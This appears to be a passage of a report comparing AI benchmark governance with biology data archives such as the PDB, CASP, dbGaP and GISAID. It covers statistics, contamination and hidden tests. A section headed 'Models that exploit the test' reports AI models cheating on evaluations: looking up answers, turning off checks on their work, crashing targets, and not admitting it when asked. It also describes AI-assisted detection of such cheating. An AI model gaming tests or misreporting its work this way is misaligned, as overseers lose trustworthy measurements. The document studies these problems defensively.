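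GenBank can't correct A itself, because only the original submitters may change an archival record. Anyone can report an error, but if the laboratory has closed or its staff don't reply, the wrong label may remain indefinitely. Swiss-Prot's editors can correct their own entry without asking anyone. NCBI also maintains a curated collection called RefSeq, in which its staff can fix problems inherited from GenBank. But curation takes so much work that Swiss-Prot covers only a small fraction of known proteins.

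AI testers can combine the two approaches by treating a model's replies as an archival record and its score as a curated one. Nobody should edit the replies after the test, but the platform should be able to correct the score without permission from the developer or whoever submitted the result.

### How precise is a score of 80%?

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and gets 400 right. Its score is 80%, but another 500 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

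√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

Now suppose a second model gets 415 of the same questions right, or 83%. The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the second model is better, because both models faced the same easy and hard questions. The answer depends on how often their results differed:

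| Only the first model was right | Only the second model was right | Gap in scores | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 25 questions | 3 points | 1.2 points |
| 25 questions | 40 questions | 3 points | 1.6 points |

In the first row, the gap is more than twice its standard error, so the second model is probably better. In the second row, the gap falls just short of the usual threshold. A reader with only the two totals can't tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to publish results question by question.

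NIST published a guide to this kind of analysis, NIST AI 800-3, in February 2026. Its summary, NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. The formula above suits generalized accuracy. It overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy because it includes the uncertainty from which questions the testers chose. If only these 500 questions matter, the only uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again.

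A hospital or school usually cares about generalized accuracy, since its staff will ask their own questions and not the benchmark's. Ranking models by generalized accuracy instead of benchmark accuracy can change the result. NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs differed reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

NIST also recommends considering a method called a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the chance *p* of a correct answer follows from the gap between them:

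log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The method often gives narrower margins of error from the same data, but it requires more assumptions. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. For example, a set of models averaged about 83% on both a task about reading small tables and a task about spotting invalid arguments. Their results on the table task were more consistent when a question was repeated, but varied more from one question to the next. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more on the table task, while repeating questions would help more on the argument task.

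The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the estimated variance between questions was 0.040, ten times the variance between AI systems.

### When the answer key is wrong

None of these formulas allows for mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 25 of the 500 questions, and nobody knows which. A model that answers everything correctly would score 95%, because its correct answers to those 25 would be marked wrong.

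The true score of the model that scored 80% could be anywhere from 75% to 85%. It would be 85% (425 right) if the model answered all 25 questions with wrong answer keys correctly and lost the marks, and 75% (375 right) if it gave the same wrong answer as the key each time. For most good models, the true score is closer to the upper limit, since a wrong answer will match a wrong key only occasionally. With four options per question and random errors, a score of 80% would imply a true accuracy of about 84%.

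Adding more questions of the same quality doesn't solve this problem. With 50,000 questions, the standard error would fall to 0.2 points and the leaderboard would look very precise, but the possible range would still be 75% to 85%.

Wrong keys do the most harm near the top of the scale. A model that scores 94% beats one that scores 93% by only five questions, fewer than the number with wrong keys. A score of 97% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match the wrong key at least ten times. Its training data may have contained the answers, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the test. Crystallographers had a similar reason to distrust 2HR0, whose measurements looked too clean.

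Testers can find many wrong answer keys by looking at which questions the best models miss. NIST suggests using the difficulty estimates from its statistical method to flag questions that may have problems. An expert should then check those questions without seeing which answer each model gave, or the corrections may favour a particular model. The expert should also check some questions where the models' answers were marked correct, since a wrong key can raise a score too.

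Mistakes in an answer key can spread in the same way as mistaken protein labels, because people often build new benchmarks from old ones. Of the three benchmarks that NIST analysed, BIG-Bench Hard is a selection from the larger BIG-Bench, and Global-MMLU Lite includes translations of questions from MMLU. Each reused question should therefore keep the identifier of the original.

### Models that exploit the test

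In some AI tests, a model carries out a task with software tools, such as repairing a program, and a separate program checks whether it succeeded. The model may find a way to pass that the testers didn't intend. Hamin and Edelman of NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, published examples from its records in December 2025. They call this cheating if it undermines what the test is supposed to measure, even if the model broke no explicit rule.

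| Test | What some models did | Share of runs that succeeded this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Looked up the answers online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Found a later version of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Turned off the checks on their work | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks using known software flaws) | Crashed the target instead of using the flaw | At least 4.8% |

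Most of these rates are too small to matter much, but 4.8 points is more than the margin of error in the 500-question example. The true rates may be higher because the researchers counted only the cases they found. Other testers have found larger effects. According to NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, performance fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks.

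The problem seems to have continued with newer models. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported on hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which every model tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, so testers need to examine the record of what a model did.

These records can be too long for people to read in full. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre used several AI models to search them. The centre first set the models to flag too much, and staff then checked the flagged cases and refined the instructions. The models became more accurate when they also had the intended solution. The PDB similarly uses software to flag unusual features and curators to decide what they mean.

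CAISI also changed the tests. It now runs coding tests without internet access, and its instructions state more clearly which methods a model may use. But if the rules are too strict, a model may fail because it can't use a tool that any human expert would use, so reviewers should also look for faults that lower scores. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records that found refusals and problems with the tools.

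### Which checks AI testers can copy

Full logs are the closest equivalent to X-ray measurements. SWE-bench publishes logs for its leaderboard entries. When users discovered that models could find the solutions in a program's stored history, outsiders checked the old logs to see how much this had affected the rankings. They could do this without rerunning the models, just as Spek could test old crystal structures with new software.

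**Independent re-scoring** takes little work once the models' replies are logged. If an expert corrects 25 answers in a key, a program can apply the new key to every stored reply, and the platform can publish the revised scores with a new version number. The PDB's yearly recalculation is a good example to follow. But re-scoring can't fix a badly worded question, because the models answered the original wording. The platform would have to drop that question from every model's score.

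**Public error notices** should appear much sooner than the PDB's withdrawals did. A delay of eight years, or even eight weeks, would make a notice useless for a model that its developer replaces after two months. A platform could flag a score as soon as its staff have a specific reason to doubt it, then give the developer and the tester a week or two to respond. It should keep showing the old score next to the corrected one, with the reason for the change. Staff would sometimes flag a correct score, and a company could lose customers in the meantime, so the notice should describe the problem without alleging misconduct.

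AI evaluation has no good equivalent of the geometry checks, which work because chemistry limits how close two atoms can be. No law of nature determines how many questions a model should get right, so a platform can't tell from the score alone whether a result is plausible. It can still check that the score matches its log and that the number of questions adds up.

Logs are also much easier to fake than X-ray measurements. Language models easily produce convincing text, so a dishonest developer could generate good replies and submit them as the output of a weaker model. An outside tester can catch a large exaggeration by rerunning a small sample of the questions. If a developer reports 80% accuracy for a model that really gets 60%, the model has less than a 1% chance of answering 40 or more of 50 randomly chosen questions correctly. The same sample would rarely expose a smaller exaggeration,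 such as reporting 80% for a model that really gets 77%.

Even this check requires access to the same model, and a company may withdraw or change it before anyone has repeated the test. Testers also usually reach a model through an API, a direct connection for programs, while most people use a chatbot with extra instructions and tools, and scores don't reliably carry over between the two. Models that anyone can download avoid much of this problem, because a tester can keep an exact copy. For other models, an independent tester should repeat the sample within days of the original test.

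## Hidden test data and restricted access

Full logs let outsiders check a score, but they also contain the test questions, and publishing those risks contamination. An AI testing platform therefore can't simply copy the PDB's open access. But structural biologists also run a contest that depends on secrecy, and have been refining its rules since 1994.

### What contamination does to a score

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for memorised test questions in four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from China's Baidu, often wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark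 with their official solutions, in one case including the original author's misspelling "examble".

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
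| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. But its real ability is probably higher than 68.6 suggests, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the published figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked questions right and about 86% of the others. One explanation is that it could have solved most of the leaked questions without memorising them. Another is that it had memorised many of the others too, and the researchers missed those leaks because they counted only exact copies. Testing ERNIE on new questions that it can't have seen would help to distinguish these explanations.

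Hiding the answers only while a model takes the test isn't enough. Terminal-Bench sets tasks for AI agents, and a separate program grades the work by rules that the agent can't see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When Qin and colleagues asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for this task, it included the range of notes allowed for each voice, which the grading program checks but the instructions don't mention. Anyone who knows choral music could guess roughly the right ranges, so this is weaker evidence that the model had seen the grading rules than a copied misspelling would be. But K3.1 Pro also stated hidden rules while working on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3.

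Contamination may affect models' rankings less than their scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 public models did on original test questions and on reworded versions. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect heavy contamination, since a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places on the reworded ones.

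These 47 models are mostly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, so the finding may not hold for newer ones such as ERNIE. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also found that signs of contamination varied between models, so two similar scores may not deserve equal trust. A correct ranking isn't always enough, because a hospital also needs to know whether the best model makes few enough mistakes to use, and an inflated score could lead it to adopt one that makes too many.

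### A round of CASP

In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years, entrants predict the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. The contest works because laboratories often know a structure months before they publish it.

The organisers of CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, ask laboratories to provide structures that they expect to make public soon. Laboratories must keep the data out of papers, preprints, conference talks and the Protein Data Bank (PDB) until the teams have made their predictions. A biologist who is depositing a structure with the PDB can mark it as a CASP target on the same form, and the organisers ask for the entry's release to be delayed by eight weeks. In return, they invite the biologist to co-author a paper in a special journal issue.

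CASP's organisers publish a protein's sequence but not its structure, which teams try to predict. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, teams that use human experts usually have two weeks to reply, while fully automatic programs have 72 hours. Each team can submit up to five models of a structure. For proteins that join together in groups, the organisers at first withhold the number of copies of each protein. They then give the number and ask for new predictions, which lets them measure how much the extra information helps.

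**Scoring.** Independent assessors compare the predictions with the structure found in the laboratory. A common measure is the global distance test, scored from 0 to 100. A program lays the prediction over the real structure and finds the percentage of building blocks that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% give a score of 82.

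CASP doesn't let assessors compete in the categories they judge, and it doesn't let teams contact them directly. Assessors can introduce new measures, but they also use the previous round's measures where possible, so that a change in the scoring doesn't look like progress.

CASP's predictions and scores go online shortly before a conference. Teams must publish a summary of their methods, or the assessors won't recognise their results. The laboratories can then release their structures, although CASP lets them keep the data confidential for longer.

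*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets in 2024. The targets came from 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries. Two drug companies, Roche and Idorsia, also provided data on 228 proteins with small molecules attached, which suggests that companies will sometimes share confidential data for a neutral test.

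CASP's secrecy made AlphaFold2's surprising results much easier to believe. Chen reports in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that scores were generally in the 30s to 50s until 2020, when AlphaFold2 began scoring in the 90s. Its makers couldn't have trained it on the answers, because the answers weren't public. CASP co-founder John Moult also values the bad results. He thinks researchers would have spent years on some popular methods if the contest hadn't shown that they didn't work.

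### How much of CASP an AI platform can copy

CASP can publish its questions because nobody can look up the answers, and working them out in a laboratory may take years. Most AI tests lack this protection, because anyone who sees a question about law or chemistry can pay an expert to answer it and then train a model on the answer. The platform therefore has to hide the questions as well as the answers. To do that, it has to control where the model runs, because a developer running the model on its own servers would receive every question.

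CASP also gets its answers almost for free, because laboratories have already paid to determine the structures for other reasons. At the $100,000 per structure that Berman and Burley assume, the 101 targets of 2024 would have cost about $10 million to produce. Most AI test questions are written specifically for tests, so a platform has to pay for each new set.

Some useful AI tests could still rely on borrowed data. Security engineers often know about a software flaw for weeks before they announce it, and research groups have results they haven't yet published. A platform could test models on this material before its owners publish it on their usual schedule. Like CASP, the platform would need to offer the owners something in return, such as credit or an early look at the test results.

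The supply of hard questions may also shrink as models improve. CASP collected 1,300 targets over its first 16 rounds, but its organisers now mainly seek structures that the newest prediction programs get wrong. They say this has made good targets harder to find.

### CASP's funding crisis

CASP had depended on a single NIH grant since 2012. The grant provided $638,990 in fiscal year 2024 and ended on 31 May 2025, according to NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Without a renewal, the contest was close to shutting down less than a year after AlphaFold2's makers won their Nobel Prize.

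Google DeepMind, the company behind AlphaFold2, then donated money, and the 17th round went ahead. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency, describes the results from the conference in Rome, where a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories. It isn't clear whether the NIH has renewed its grant, although CASP's website still names the NIH institute as a sponsor.

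This rescue meant that a former winner was helping to pay for the contest. The risk of favouritism is fairly small, since the assessors are independent and anyone can compare the published predictions with the structures. A donation from a competitor would be much more worrying in a test with hidden questions, because outsiders couldn't check the scores in this way.

A company may also lose interest in paying for the contest once it has achieved its own goals. In August 2026, Scientific American reported that DeepMind had dissolved the team that made AlphaFold (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*). Moult wasn't surprised, because the company had achieved what it set out to do.

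CASP's yearly grant was only about 6% of what the PDB's US centre now receives. If the agencies that fund the PDB added CASP to their joint award, the contest would no longer depend on one grant or one company.

### NIST's hidden tests

NIST's AITE platform also relies on borrowed data, but unlike CASP's organisers, NIST runs the models itself. Organisations that lend data learn in return how well leading models do on their tasks, and developers learn how their models compare with others. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for unclassified material that still needs safeguards.

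In AITE's quantum-dot test, the model looks at part of a chart of electrical measurements and estimates the probability that it shows one dot, two or none. In the genome test, it looks at an image of a small region of the genome and decides whether a list of variants is correct. In the public-safety test, it decides whether three frames from a video show an emergency. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gave scores for one model in August 2026, called only "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tests:

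| Test | Score | 95% confidence interval | Score from giving the same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 0.27 | 0.24–0.30 | About 0.22 |
| Genome variants | 0.561 | 0.549–0.572 | 0.50 |
| Public-safety events | 0.069 | 0.031–0.104 | Depends on how NIST weights the two kinds of error |

The last column isn't from NIST. The genome test score is the average of two error rates, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.50, with 0% on one and 100% on the other. The example model did worse. On the quantum test, it probably also did worse than a model that always gave the three options equal odds. Such a model would score about 0.22, assuming that NIST averages the error over the options and each chart has one right answer. NIST could help readers by printing a baseline like this beside every score.

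NIST plans to expand in four phases, but hasn't set dates for them. In the first, it will accept very few new tests and models, mainly to practise working with outsiders. The second will add a few more and try new kinds of task. The third will add many more tests and models, and the fourth will continue that growth and adapt the platform to new needs. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. It scheduled the first evaluation period to begin in August 2026, but there has been little public sign of growth since.

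Taking part is voluntary. None of the first three tasks measures a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon. They are therefore a sensible way to practise, because a leaked question would spoil a test without endangering anyone. But good results on them would be weak evidence of a model's safety, and NIST warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on other tasks.

### Data that could harm people

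Some data would be dangerous or invasive to publish even if nobody trained a model on them. Biologists handle such data through a system called controlled access. The best-known example is NCBI's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds DNA and health data from people who took part in medical studies.

Anyone can read dbGaP's study descriptions, questionnaires and lists of what the researchers measured. To get data on individual people, an applicant must be a senior researcher, roughly at the level of a tenure-track professor, and must explain how they will use the data. An official at their institution must also sign the request. A committee of NIH staff then decides whether the project fits what the participants agreed to. For example, some people gave their DNA only for research on diabetes. Approved researchers promise not to identify anyone or pass the data on, and they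 must renew their access each year. Since April 2025 the NIH has refused access to institutions in China, Russia and four other countries.

Other databases have lighter restrictions. GISAID, which holds virus sequences, gives data to people who identify themselves and accept its terms.

An AI platform could use a system like dbGaP's for test questions on subjects such as making viruses more infectious. It could publish the number of questions, their subjects, who wrote them and how human experts scored, and let approved researchers see the questions themselves. But dbGaP lets researchers copy data to their own institution's computers, and a single leaked copy could ruin a test. Requiring researchers to work on the platform's computers would be safer. The committee that approves researchers would also need a clear written standard for its decisions, as the NIH's committees have in the participants'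 consent forms. Otherwise it could turn critics away without giving a good reason.

Even summary data can reveal more than the publisher intended. dbGaP used to publish averages of the DNA data from each study's participants. In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could use such averages to work out whether that person had taken part. Each participant's DNA shifts the averages slightly towards it, and the shifts add up over many thousands of positions. The NIH withdrew the averages, then made them public again for most studies in 2018 after deciding that the risk was low.

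Leaderboards can leak information about a hidden test in a similar way. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a model to a hidden test of 500 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the best version would score about 84.5% by luck alone. Real versions share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but the developer could still advertise a higher score than the model would get on new questions.

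The Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest to predict how cells respond when scientists silence a gene, deals with this by splitting its data into three parts. Chen reports that competitors could train their models on data for 150 genes and see their scores for another 50 on a live leaderboard. The organisers held back data for 100 more genes to decide the final ranking. AITE could do the same, or limit how often each developer submits a model.

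### Checking a test that nobody can see

Keeping a test secret helps protect it from contamination, but also makes the tester harder to criticise. If 25 of a test's 500 answers were wrong, no outsider could tell. A tester could also choose questions that favour a particular company, or quietly drop a question after seeing the results.

Officials may also withhold information that wouldn't spoil a test if released. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in autumn 2026 that the White House had refused to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Contamination is a good reason to hide test questions, but not the rules for deciding which models to test. Outsiders may not even see the scores from the classified benchmarking that the US government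 ordered in June 2026.

There are four main ways to make a hidden test easier to check:

| Remedy | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public methods with private questions | The design, sample questions and scoring rules | Doesn't reveal mistakes in the hidden questions |
| Outside auditors | A sample of the hidden questions, through the auditors | Many experts have ties to AI companies |
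| Rotating questions | Each batch of old questions | New questions are expensive |
| Delayed release | Every question, after the test ends | Corrections may come too late to be useful |

Publishing the methods takes little work and should be standard. NIST already publishes a plan for each AITE test, including the measure and the number of trials. A platform can also prove that it didn't change the questions later by putting the test file through a hash function, a formula that produces a short code from a file, and publishing the code before testing starts. Changing even one letter of the file changes the code. The auditors can check the file against the code straight away, and the public can do so if the platform ever releases the questions.

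Auditors can check a random sample instead of the whole test. If 25 of the 500 answers are wrong, an expert who checks 50 random questions has about a 93% chance of finding at least one mistake. Finding one would justify checking the rest. The platform could follow CASP's rule for assessors and bar auditors from working on any model being tested. It should also let them publish their criticisms without its approval, as long as they don't reveal the questions.

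Rotating questions costs more. If a 500-question test cost $2 million, or $4,000 per question, replacing 100 questions a year would cost $400,000. Each year, the platform would publish the 100 oldest questions and the models' replies to them, so no question would stay in use for more than five years. It would use the other 400 to compare one year's models with the next year's. Without these shared questions, a rise in scores might only mean that the new questions were easier.

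Replacing test questions more often would give better protection. Xiao and Cheng mention benchmarks that replace their questions faster than developers train new models, so a model is rarely tested on a question it was trained on. A government platform could do this only in subjects where new questions are easy to produce, such as recent news or newly reported software faults.

Releasing everything after a delay suits a test that the platform already plans to retire. By then most models probably score close to full marks, so the questions are of little use as a test, but researchers can still use them to recheck old scores. The platform should set the release date in advance, because otherwise its staff can keep finding reasons to postpone it.

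Neither rotation nor delayed release works for dangerous questions, since instructions for making a weapon don't become safe when a test ends. Those tests depend on independent experts to audit them. The government would have to give these auditors security clearance and pay them itself, so that they don't depend on the AI companies for work.

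## Governance and neutrality

Paying auditors with public money makes them less dependent on AI companies but gives the government some influence over them. An evaluation platform can face pressure from the government that funds it and from the companies that supply its data or money. Its managers also have interests, such as keeping their contract and their reputation.

### Where the pressure comes from

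A government can cut off a database host's funding, as the NIH did to FlyBase's host, or stop a testing centre from publishing, as the White House has done with reports on AI. Good statistics and careful curation can't prevent either. The best protection is a partner in another country with its own funder, a full copy of the records and the right to publish them.

Companies can influence evaluations by refusing to take part or by paying only for tests likely to suit them. Equal fees and published contracts reduce this influence.

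An organisation that runs a database has interests of its own, which are easy to overlook. It may restrict copying so that nobody can replace it, or be slow to admit a mistake. A funder can replace even a long-standing host through open competition, provided the winner can get all the data. Brookhaven lost the Protein Data Bank (PDB) this way after 27 years.

| Source of pressure | What could go wrong | Main safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
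|---|---|---|---|
| The funder's government | It cuts the money or stops publication | Partners abroad with their own funders and full copies | Slower decisions and some duplicated work |
| Companies | They withhold models or pay for favourable tests | Equal fees, public contracts and no veto over results | Some companies may not take part |
| The host | It protects its contract or hides mistakes | Outside advisers, open competition and free copying | Staff time, and disruption if the host changes |

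### The Worldwide Protein Data Bank agreement

By the early 2000s, laboratories could submit protein structures to centres in the United States, Britain and Japan. If the centres' archives had diverged, biologists might have found different versions of a structure depending on where they looked. In 2003 the heads of the three centres, Helen Berman, Kim Henrick and Haruki Nakamura, announced that they would maintain one archive together as the Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB).

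The partners' agreement serves as a charter, committing them to a single archive that is free for everyone and uses common formats. Each centre raises money in its own region and processes structures mainly from there. The US centre handles the Americas and Oceania, the European centre Europe and Africa, and the Japanese centre most of Asia, so depositors don't choose who checks their work.

The US centre is also the archive keeper, so only its staff can change the master copy. The other centres send it their finished entries, and all the centres release the same update each week. Having one keeper prevents two centres from editing an entry in different ways. The centres still compete through their websites, where each offers its own search tools and graphics for the same data.

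An outside advisory committee meets every year. Its members include scientists from the different regions and representatives of bodies such as the International Union of Crystallography. The committee can't force the centres to do anything, but its members know the field well enough to notice if a centre is neglecting the archive, and the centres' funders would probably take a public complaint seriously.

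The partnership has grown slowly. A data bank for nuclear magnetic resonance joined in 2006, and one for electron microscopy became a full member in 2021. Protein Data Bank China, based in Shanghai, joined as an associate member in 2022, when the number of structures from Asia was rising fast. As an associate, a new centre can learn the shared software and checks before it takes on all the duties of a full member.

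The keeper is the weak point of this arrangement because it has to obey US law. If a future administration ordered it to remove every structure from a particular country, the master copy would change. The European and Japanese centres would still have the old files and could appoint a new keeper, but they would have to agree on one while thousands of programs were still fetching data from the old address.

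### The exchange of DNA data

No central body runs GenBank and its partner databases in Europe and Japan. Each accepts sequences from researchers and sends its new records to the other two every day, so all three hold nearly the same collection. Each assigns accession identifiers from its own range, so no two records get the same one. Only the database that first received a record can update it.

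The partners call their arrangement the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration. In 2002 its advisers published a short set of policies in the journal *Science*. Under these policies, anyone may use the data, the databases can't attach restrictions to a record, and records stay permanently accessible. A scientist who dislikes one partner can submit to another, and the data will reach the same users.

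This exchange is harder for one government to disrupt than the PDB's arrangement, because no single organisation controls the master copy. It also requires more coordination, because all three databases must be able to read one another's records, so their operators must agree on any new field. The PDB has far fewer entries and revises them more often, for example when it corrects atom names across the archive, so having one organisation keep the master copy suits it better.

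### What extra copies protect

Separate funders matter more than the number of centres for keeping at least one centre funded. Suppose each of three centres has a 5% chance of losing its funding in a given year. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that all three lose it in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If all three depend on the same government, the chance could be close to 5%.

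Duplicating a database across several centres costs little compared with producing its data. In 2023 the PDB's US centre spent $4.7 million on preserving and distributing the archive. If the European and Japanese centres each spent as much, the duplication would cost $9.4 million a year, or about 0.6% of the cost of producing that year's new structures at $100,000 each. Checking new entries adds little to this cost because the centres divide the work.

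Extra copies don't protect against errors, since the partners copy wrong labels along with correct ones. They also copy withdrawals. In June 2020, the NIH removed some early coronavirus sequences from its raw data archive at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. A year later, the biologist Jesse Bloom recovered some of the files from Google's cloud storage. A partner that must follow every withdrawal offers little protection against a submitter who wants data to disappear, so at least one copy should keep withdrawn records, with a note explaining the withdrawal.

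An AI testing platform could share its published scores and logs in the same way, at little cost. Hidden questions need more care because each extra copy could leak, so the platform could leave one encrypted copy with a partner abroad, to be opened only if the platform closes. Having a second institute rerun the tests would cost much more than storing a second copy of the results, but it would also catch a biased tester. Two institutes could share this cost by each repeating a small random sample of the other's tests.

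### GISAID and the price of attracting data

Open archives are easy to use, but some laboratories don't want to submit data to them. During the bird flu outbreaks of the mid-2000s, scientists in affected countries worried that better-equipped laboratories abroad would analyse their sequences and publish first. Their governments also objected that foreign companies could use the viruses to make vaccines that poorer countries couldn't afford. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization for this reason.

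GISAID, which opened its flu database in 2008, offered these laboratories more control. Access is free, but users must give their names and sign an agreement. They promise to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and share the sequences only with people who have also signed. GenBank imposes none of these conditions.

Chinese laboratories shared some of the first coronavirus genomes through GISAID in January 2020, and by 2023 the database held more than 15 million. Its terms probably explain only part of this success, because flu laboratories already knew the system and its staff checked new submissions quickly. Britain's sequencing consortium submitted its genomes to both GISAID and an open archive, so it evidently didn't need the protection of GISAID's terms. The terms mattered most to laboratories that would otherwise have kept their data to themselves.

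GISAID bans users from passing on its sequences, which makes research harder to check. Scientists who analyse the data can't publish the sequences alongside their results, so readers have to register and download them from GISAID themselves. In early 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking laboratories to submit coronavirus genomes to the open archives as well.

A more serious dispute followed in March 2023. Scientists outside China found genetic data on GISAID from swabs taken at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known Covid patients had worked or shopped. The Chinese team that had uploaded the data had not yet published its own paper. The outside scientists released an analysis showing that some of the swabs contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. GISAID then suspended the outside scientists' accounts.

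GISAID said the scientists had broken the agreement by publishing before the Chinese team and not trying hard enough to collaborate. The scientists said they had contacted the team and offered to work together. GISAID later restored their access. Some enforcement is necessary, because laboratories would have little reason to trust the terms if people could ignore them without consequence. But GISAID had written the rule, judged the case and imposed the penalty itself. An investigation by *Science* that spring also found that outsiders had trouble working out who governed GISAID.

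GISAID has remained important for tracking flu and coronaviruses, but researchers' access still depends on its operators' decisions. Nextstrain, a project that maps how viruses evolve, reported that GISAID had stopped updating its bulk file of coronavirus genomes in October 2025. Nextstrain could continue its work with data from the open archives, though they cover some countries less well.

Pathoplexus, a virus database that scientists launched in 2024, tries to combine the two approaches. Laboratories can restrict the use of their sequences for up to a year, after which Pathoplexus makes the data open and shares them with the international exchange. This protects a team that is writing a paper without giving anyone permanent control.

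An AI platform could make developers a similar offer with a much shorter delay. It might give a company 14 days to check a result for factual errors, then publish the result automatically. Disputes over access should go to a panel whose members don't work for the platform, under rules the platform has published in advance.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very difficult maths problems. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of them. A month later OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

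Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that the group should have pushed harder for the right to be open about it.

The arrangement has a reasonable defence. Writing these problems takes experts many hours, and the benchmark might not have existed without OpenAI's money. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not see. OpenAI also had its own reason to avoid contamination, since its researchers could not measure their progress with a contaminated benchmark.

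Outsiders can't check a company's verbal promise not to train on the test questions. A company can also benefit from seeing the questions without training on them. It could use them to decide which skills to work on, or to choose the version of a model that scores best on them.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290, so the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.7 points and is too large to be luck. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and that the two sets of problems differed. OpenAI had also tested a different model in December. Given these other possible explanations, the gap isn't evidence of cheating.

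Secrecy caused most of the damage to trust. If Epoch had named its funder in the first announcement and withheld a fifth of the problems from the start, readers could have judged the 25% score for themselves.

### DualChem

The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, has a similar partnership with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark. It has 600 chemistry questions, such as how to make a particular molecule, that could serve useful or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

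Scale tested about 30 leading models. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67%. FedScoop reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The partnership began in February 2025 under a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a US agency and a company do research together. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, defends the division of labour, saying that the government chose chemistry as the subject, Scale had the staff to build the test, and officials will decide what the results mean for policy. Scale also keeps the questions hidden.

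Those are real advantages, and a government centre would struggle to hire enough chemists for every subject it needs to cover. But Scale has commercial ties to the industry it tests. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Scale also hopes to build more tests for the government and describes DualChem, its first, as a possible "blueprint", so it has a reason to present DualChem as a success.

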